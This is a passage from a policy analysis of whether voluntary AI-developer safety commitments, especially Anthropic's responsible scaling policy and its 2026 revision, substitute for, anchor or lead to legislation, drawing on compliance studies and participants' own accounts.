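An if-then commitment might affect legislation differently. A promise to pause sounds more serious than a promise to hire an evaluator, so it might reassure lawmakers more. But it also puts in writing that a model could become too dangerous to release, which gives lawmakers a reason to ask who will decide when that has happened. Britain is the only one of the four cases that bears directly on the question, because its government asked for if-then commitments and then considered a law. The promises came before a commitment to legislate, and ministers reportedly delayed the bill for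 other reasons. One country can't settle the question, but Britain's case supports the substitution claim less than the accord does.

### Deadlines, proposals and the next Congress

The White House has since tried to make the accord more concrete. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). In early December the task force and the companies agreed that the companies would have internal safety teams and arrangements with outside evaluators by 31 December 2026, and internal controls and independent review committees by 31 January 2027.

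LaCasse describes the deadlines as binding but adds that nobody knows what, if anything, will happen to a company that misses one. The deadlines are more useful than the accord alone in one respect, because outsiders can see when a company misses them.

Some developers now propose laws much stricter than anything they have signed. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators stationed inside the companies, and government power to block risky training. He also wanted developers to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build its successor, but he opposed a general pause. OpenAI published its views on regulation at about the same time. In early December, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates asked Congress for mandatory safety disclosures and a separate AI regulator.

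Amodei's proposals would take away decisions that the accord leaves to developers. They count against a simple version of the anchoring claim, in which companies support only laws that match what they already do. Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture". Critics of RSPs had made the same charge in 2023, but they feared that rules written by the companies would be too weak, while Sacks was attacking a plan for strict rules.

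In April, Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington* (2026) took a more cynical view, concluding that AI companies can propose sweeping policies knowing the proposals will probably fail, and later claim to have warned Washington. Companies risk little by making proposals while Congress is deadlocked, but they will risk more when a committee starts drafting and they have to say which clauses they accept.

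That may happen soon. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. Company leaders had been preparing for this since at least the week of the accord, according to *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* (Gold, 2026). After the election, Transformer judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though Trump would still have to sign it. Cruz will lose his committee chair, but any senator can still refuse unanimous consent, and Republicans can filibuster a bill with fewer than 60 votes.

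For the first time, Congress may have a frontier AI bill with majority support while a pledge from all the leading American companies is in force. If Trump vetoes such a bill and cites the accord as his reason, that will be the clearest evidence yet for the substitution claim. If Congress writes the four layers into law and stops there, that will be the first federal example of anchoring. The stepping-stone claim would be supported by a law that goes further than the four layers, with sponsors who can cite what the companies' new evaluators and review committees found, or failed to find, in their first months.

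## Whether developers kept their commitments, and what the authors concluded

Critics first accused AI companies of safety-washing in 2023, before anyone could compare the companies' promises with their conduct. Researchers have since scored the White House pledges and the frontier safety frameworks, and the people who designed the first if-then commitments have said publicly which of their hopes came true.

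### Compliance with the White House pledges

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the 16 companies that signed the White House commitments. They broke the eight pledges into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had outsiders attack its models and whether it had a program to detect insider threats. A company earned a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed it had done what it promised. Two researchers scored every company independently, agreed on about three quarters of the 480 answers, and settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues.

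OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent, though Apple had signed a year after the first companies. The average was 53 percent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for leading developers, averaged 74 percent, and the other ten companies averaged 41 percent.

The companies scored worst on protecting their models' weights, averaging about 17 percent. Wang and colleagues also give 22.9 percent, but the individual scores they describe fit the lower average. Eleven companies scored zero, which means only that the researchers found no published evidence. The companies had promised to protect the weights but hadn't promised to describe how, and a detailed description could help a thief. Some of them also build few models of their own, so the pledge hardly applied to them.

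The pledge to reward outsiders for reporting flaws is a better test, because a reward attracts nobody unless the company advertises it. Companies averaged 34 percent on it, and eight scored zero, so some of those eight probably did not keep their promise to the White House.

High scores can mislead too. The highest average, 92 percent, was for marking AI-generated audio and images, but half the companies got the points without doing anything because they made no models that produce either.

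Wang and colleagues concluded that the pledges were too vague and that nobody had set up a way to monitor them. They suggested that future signers publish a report, perhaps after six months, on what they had done and what they had changed. Without such reports, the scores cannot show whether a company acted because of its promise or would have done the same anyway.

Weak pledges and poor disclosure are enough to explain the low scores, but neither shows that a company signed to avoid a law. A company trying to avoid a law would have good reason to publish more, because it would want lawmakers to see it keeping its word.

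### What the frameworks commit companies to

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues graded the text of the twelve published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. They adapted the criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored 34 percent and OpenAI 33, while Cohere came last with 8. The median was 18 percent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent.

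Siméon Campos, a co-author of the study, had argued in 2023 that RSPs ignored how other dangerous industries manage risk. The study therefore scores the frameworks against a standard much like the one he had wanted. SaferAI, the organization behind the study, had also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that ranked third. Stelling and colleagues call their benchmark aspirational and accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

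The scores on individual topics are more informative than the totals. Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50 percent for having a defined procedure for deciding whether to develop or release a model. But all twelve scored below 25 percent for stating, in terms an outsider could check, how much risk they would accept. Most frameworks describe how the company will decide, but not how dangerous a model would have to be for the company to decide against it. The median score for safeguards against losing control of a model was 6 percent.

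These scores rate companies' documents, so a careful company can score badly because it publishes little, while a careless one can score well by making good promises. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without publishing the model's test results, although it had committed to sharing them in its framework. Grok 4 also exceeded thresholds for hacking ability that xAI had set in a draft framework, and xAI left those thresholds out of the final version, published the next month. Dropping them broke no final commitment, but thresholds give the public very little protection if a company can remove them after its model exceeds them.

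### Promises that companies rewrote

A company can avoid breaking a commitment by changing it first. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared twelve pairs of successive framework versions from seven companies and traced what happened to each commitment. Three quarters of the significant changes to existing commitments weakened or removed them, or moved them to another document or a list of recommendations. The companies also added 173 new commitments. If these count as improvements, weakenings make up slightly less than half of all the changes.

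Most of the companies published explanations of their revisions. Someone who read only these would have missed 30 percent of the changes and had only a vague idea of another 34 percent. Companies were less likely to clearly announce changes that weakened their commitments than changes that strengthened them. Zhu does not infer that they meant to hide anything, since the people who write the explanations may be more eager to describe new measures.

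Claude models did much of the coding for the study and the main reliability checks, and no second person coded the changes independently. The models often disagreed with Zhu about whether an announcement was clear or only partial, but they agreed much more often about whether a company had mentioned a change at all, so the 30 percent figure is more reliable.

California's SB 53 requires a company to justify a material change to its framework but not to list every commitment it has altered. Zhu found no sign that companies became more open after the law took effect in January 2026, though the comparison rests on only eight revisions. He proposes that the law require companies to list each change and its direction. A regulator could then see whether a company that complies with its current framework is still bound by what it promised a year ago.

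### The safeguards that Anthropic built

The best evidence that a voluntary commitment changed a company's conduct comes from Anthropic. Its RSP required stricter safeguards, known as ASL-3, for models that might help people with modest resources make chemical or biological weapons. In May 2025, Anthropic activated these safeguards for a new model, although no law required it to. It had not shown that the model was that dangerous, but it could no longer make a good case that the model was not. A careful if-then commitment should require caution under this kind of uncertainty, as Anthropic's did.

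Anthropic says that the policy led it to develop better classifiers, which are filters that check users' requests and the model's answers. In February 2026, Karnofsky believed that Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to jailbreaks on these subjects without something very much like the policy.

His explanation is mostly about how a large company works. Engineers had to build the filters into Anthropic's products and keep them cheap to run. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests the filters blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and make sure partners selling access to the models used the same filters. Many of these people had other priorities and their own views about what was dangerous. The RSP showed them all that the company's leaders had publicly committed to the goal. Later, when someone proposed loosening a filter, colleagues would point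 out that Anthropic would have to explain the change in its next public report on the safeguards.

Karnofsky was less sure that the work on jailbreaks deserved all the effort it received, and he called the effect on security mixed. Some employees thought the ASL-3 security standard required Anthropic to stop even a technically skilled insider with authorized access from stealing a model's weights. Others thought it required much less. Karnofsky considered the stricter reading unrealistic in the time available and the looser one not very ambitious. If the company's own staff could not agree on what the policy required, a regulator would struggle to enforce it.

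Karnofsky was judging his own work, but his account is specific, and Anthropic reports that some other companies have since adopted similar filters against biological weapons. This evidence counts against the view that if-then commitments were only for show. We can't tell from it whether Anthropic would have paused, because the company found that it could put the safeguards in place at a reasonable cost.

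### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's RSP, released on 24 February 2026, removed what the company had called a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

The old promise had an escape clause. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organization GovAI, that the clause originally applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer heading for imminent catastrophe. The second version of the RSP broadened it to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to cross one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection, although the company said it would also press the US government to regulate.

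| Subject | Earlier RSP | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| **Pausing** | Anthropic would not train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards | No general promise to pause |
| **Current safeguards** | ASL-3 | ASL-3, whatever rivals do |
| **Stronger safeguards** | Required as capabilities grew, unless rivals lacked them | Mostly recommendations for the whole industry; Anthropic will try to match a rival's better safeguards if the cost is similar |
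| **Theft of weights by states** | Protection required at a higher capability level | A recommendation for the industry |
| **Models that automate AI research** | A case that risks were acceptable, once a model could do an entry-level researcher's job | A single, higher threshold; a "strong argument" for safety is an industry recommendation |
| **Plans** | Later safety levels, largely undefined | A public roadmap of goals that are not "hard commitments" |
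| **Reporting** | Reports linked to particular capabilities and safeguards | A Risk Report every three to six months, which also covers some models used only inside the company |

Anthropic gave several reasons. Its tests could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue that the risk is low, but passing does not prove that the risk is high. It supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that stronger models are available by the time they end.

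Anthropic also said that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that it could not meet the requirements for more dangerous models on its own. It cited a report by RAND, a research organization, which found that security good enough to stop the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3, described another problem. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the dangerous capabilities, or that the safeguards would be ready in time, because admitting that a model had crossed one of the next thresholds could have forced Anthropic to stop. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would cross those thresholds within two years. Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made any unreasonable judgments, but he wanted to remove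 the pressure.

This problem affects any if-then commitment in which the company decides for itself whether a model has reached the tripwire. The more burdensome the promised response, the more reason the company has to deny that the tripwire has been reached. A law could solve this by giving the decision to someone else. A duty to comply with a self-written framework does not solve it, and a fine could make it worse.

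The timing also fits the substitution claim that companies will weaken their promises once the threat of a law has passed. Karnofsky noted that RSPs appeared when the prospects for aggressive regulation seemed close to their peak, and Anthropic dropped its promise in what it called an anti-regulatory climate. But the threat had passed only at the federal level. Karnofsky began pushing for the change in February 2025, and California and New York enacted their laws while he was doing so. Anthropic supported California's law. He also said that the main reason for the revision was to fix design flaws, not recent disappointment with politics.

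Stelling and colleagues praised Anthropic for explaining the revision at length, unlike other companies they had studied. Zhu counted 86 significant changes, of which 56 weakened, removed or moved a commitment and four strengthened one. But Anthropic's explanation omitted 27 of these changes, including the removal of a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. The company had published marked-up copies of five other revisions, but not of this one, its largest.

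SB 53 could not have preserved Anthropic's promise to pause, because a developer may remove a promise from its framework. The promise was also probably never enforceable in California, because it was in the RSP and Anthropic meets its duties there through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. Outsiders cannot fully check that framework. Zhu found that Anthropic had issued four versions of it by July 2026 and withdrawn the texts of the first three.

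### How others reacted

Williams and Freund disliked version 3 at first but came to view it more favorably. They worried that Anthropic was now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause would have drawn public scrutiny and perhaps a response from regulators, but a report that admits a high risk and defends the release would probably attract less attention. Anthropic would also mostly review its own Risk Reports, because version 3 requires outside review only in rare circumstances.

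However, they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. They valued the new reports, especially those on models the public cannot use. They also pointed out that if Anthropic believed only collective action could keep the risks low, it should be pushing harder for regulation. Amodei's November 2026 proposals partly addressed that criticism.

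Other critics were angrier about how Anthropic had described the old policy. One said that employees had insisted more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company, but exempted Karnofsky, whose statements had been consistent. Another said that people had chosen careers because of the promise to pause. Karnofsky had seen few specific examples of this, but he accepted that the policy had given the impression of a binding unilateral commitment and that Anthropic was responsible for it.

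This is the best-supported charge of safety-washing against an if-then commitment. Anthropic had published the escape clause, so it had not hidden the limits of its promise. But Williams and Freund note that the clause was in a footnote and the company did not correct people who thought the promise was firmer than it was. Lawmakers who knew the RSP only by reputation could easily have made the same mistake.

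Williams and Freund also feared that other companies would use version 3 as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks. Companies' 2026 revisions do not show a general retreat. By Zhu's count, Google DeepMind and Meta strengthened more of their existing commitments than they weakened, and Meta added 57 new ones. Microsoft, Naver and xAI weakened more than they strengthened. The count does not show whether any of these companies was responding to Anthropic.

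The dispute reached a wider public in November, just before Anthropic's initial public offering. In *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, contrasted Anthropic's safety branding with its "reckless attempt to build recursively self-improving AI", meaning AI that repeatedly makes itself more capable. The group had organized a declaration called the MisAnthropic Statement. Constantin's *‘Not a safe AI company’* (2026) reports that the organizers also cited Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment.

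More than 1,000 people had signed within a week, according to the group's newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Hendrycks, who had welcomed the Seoul commitments in 2024 as a foundation for regulation, signed alongside Nobel and Turing prize winners, but also Beff Jezos, a prominent advocate of faster AI development. People can agree that a company's safety claims are false and still disagree about whether to respond with a law, much as Kolcava's survey participants lost trust in companies without becoming more supportive of regulation. Anthropic raised more than $81 billion the next day, so investors did not seem deterred.

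On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The company was therefore still willing to hold back after dropping its promise to pause. But the old promise covered training as well as release, and outsiders could tell from it in advance what would make the company stop. Lawmakers can copy much less from a pause that a company's leaders choose at the time.

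### The authors' verdicts on their own plan

In 2023, Anthropic presented the RSP as a prototype for regulation. In its February 2026 review, the company says that frameworks like its own helped inform SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's Code of Practice, and that the policy was meant to encourage this kind of transparency. The legal texts support the claim of influence well for the two state laws and less directly for the EU code. Anthropic also takes credit for encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar frameworks.

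A more ambitious part of the plan failed. Anthropic had hoped that when one of its models crossed a threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act. But it was unsure whether its models had crossed the thresholds, so it had a weak case to make to others. Anthropic also says that governments have moved slowly and that safety has yet to win meaningful support at the federal level in the United States.

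The ambiguity matters for law as well as voluntary promises. Transformer argued for passing if-then rules early, assuming that evidence of danger would eventually trigger them. Anthropic's experience suggests that this evidence may never be clear. A statute would therefore have to specify what happens when the tests are inconclusive, for instance by requiring the safeguards unless the developer can show they are unnecessary.

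Karnofsky wrote that having a policy like an RSP was "a substantial chunk" of the most promising regulation that had passed or come close to passing. He did not think, though, that governments had come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards, or a pause under certain conditions. In 2023 he had hoped that political will would push laws beyond company practice, but he now thought it had fallen well short.

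He was right about specific safeguards but somewhat too pessimistic about pauses. The California and New York legislatures had each passed a ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, and the European Code includes a conditional delay. All three provisions went beyond requiring companies to have a policy, though none specified a method of protection.

Karnofsky also came close to stating the anchoring claim. He wrote that in the current political climate, it is much easier for regulation to require what developers already do than what none of them does. Critics treat this as a reason to distrust company frameworks, but Karnofsky concluded that companies should adopt more safety practices that don't slow them down, so that governments can later require them. If he is right, voluntary action can lead to stricter laws, but only as strict as the practices companies are willing to adopt first.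 A pause is unlikely to become law this way, because it slows a company down by definition.

During the debate over version 3, Hubinger said that the case for RSPs had always depended heavily on their becoming regulation, the second step in his 2023 account. He now thought this extremely unlikely, and concluded that people should give that case less weight. He thought Anthropic had turned to a different strategy based on transparency.

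One of the critics thought the whole approach had taken up too much money and talent. In this critic's view, people worried about AI in 2023 could either ask governments to slow AI down or build tests and commitments that might justify doing so later. They put most of their money and talent into the second option, and governments then showed even less interest in conditional rules than in direct ones. This is a version of the substitution claim in which the commitments distracted campaigners rather than lawmakers.

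Karnofsky disagreed. He had seen almost no political interest in slowing AI immediately, and more in laws based on company frameworks. The laws that have passed support his view of what was achievable, but they cannot show what a larger campaign for direct limits would have won.

### How much the testimony is worth

Anthropic, Karnofsky and Hubinger know what the policies were for and how the company used them, but their accounts are not independent, because both men have worked for Anthropic. The company also had an interest in taking credit for new laws. Its claim to that credit is believable mainly because California's legislature also cited company frameworks in its findings for SB 53.

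Anthropic's complaint that governments were slow sounds like an admission of failure, but it also makes the company look more reasonable for giving up an expensive promise if governments are to blame for the lack of collective action. Some of its staff had an incentive to believe governments were to blame, whether or not it was true.

Other parts of the testimony are harder to explain by self-interest, since an employee trying to persuade lawmakers that voluntary commitments were enough would be unlikely to include them. Karnofsky wrote that he did not believe any leading AI company would pause or slow down significantly because of such a policy. He said regulators might conclude from this that the companies' safety standards were empty talk, or that they could not leave safety to the companies, and he thought both conclusions were mostly true.

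Karnofsky also said that a voluntary pause had never been one of his main goals. His earlier writing largely supports this, because his Carnegie Endowment primer allowed escape clauses and called for eventual regulation. But the primer defined an if-then commitment partly by the promise to delay, and readers could reasonably have expected companies to keep that promise. The difference between what the designers expected and what the public heard is the strongest evidence here for safety-washing, even if nobody intended to deceive.

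These witnesses know much less about whether the policies made laws more or less likely. They can describe what Anthropic did and what its staff observed in policy discussions, but they cannot say how Newsom or a senator would have acted without the policies. Their pessimism about regulation also predates the hacking incidents disclosed in September 2026 and the November election. If Congress passes a strong law in 2027, Hubinger will have given up on his plan's second step too early, though the incidents may have done more than the RSPs to get it passed.
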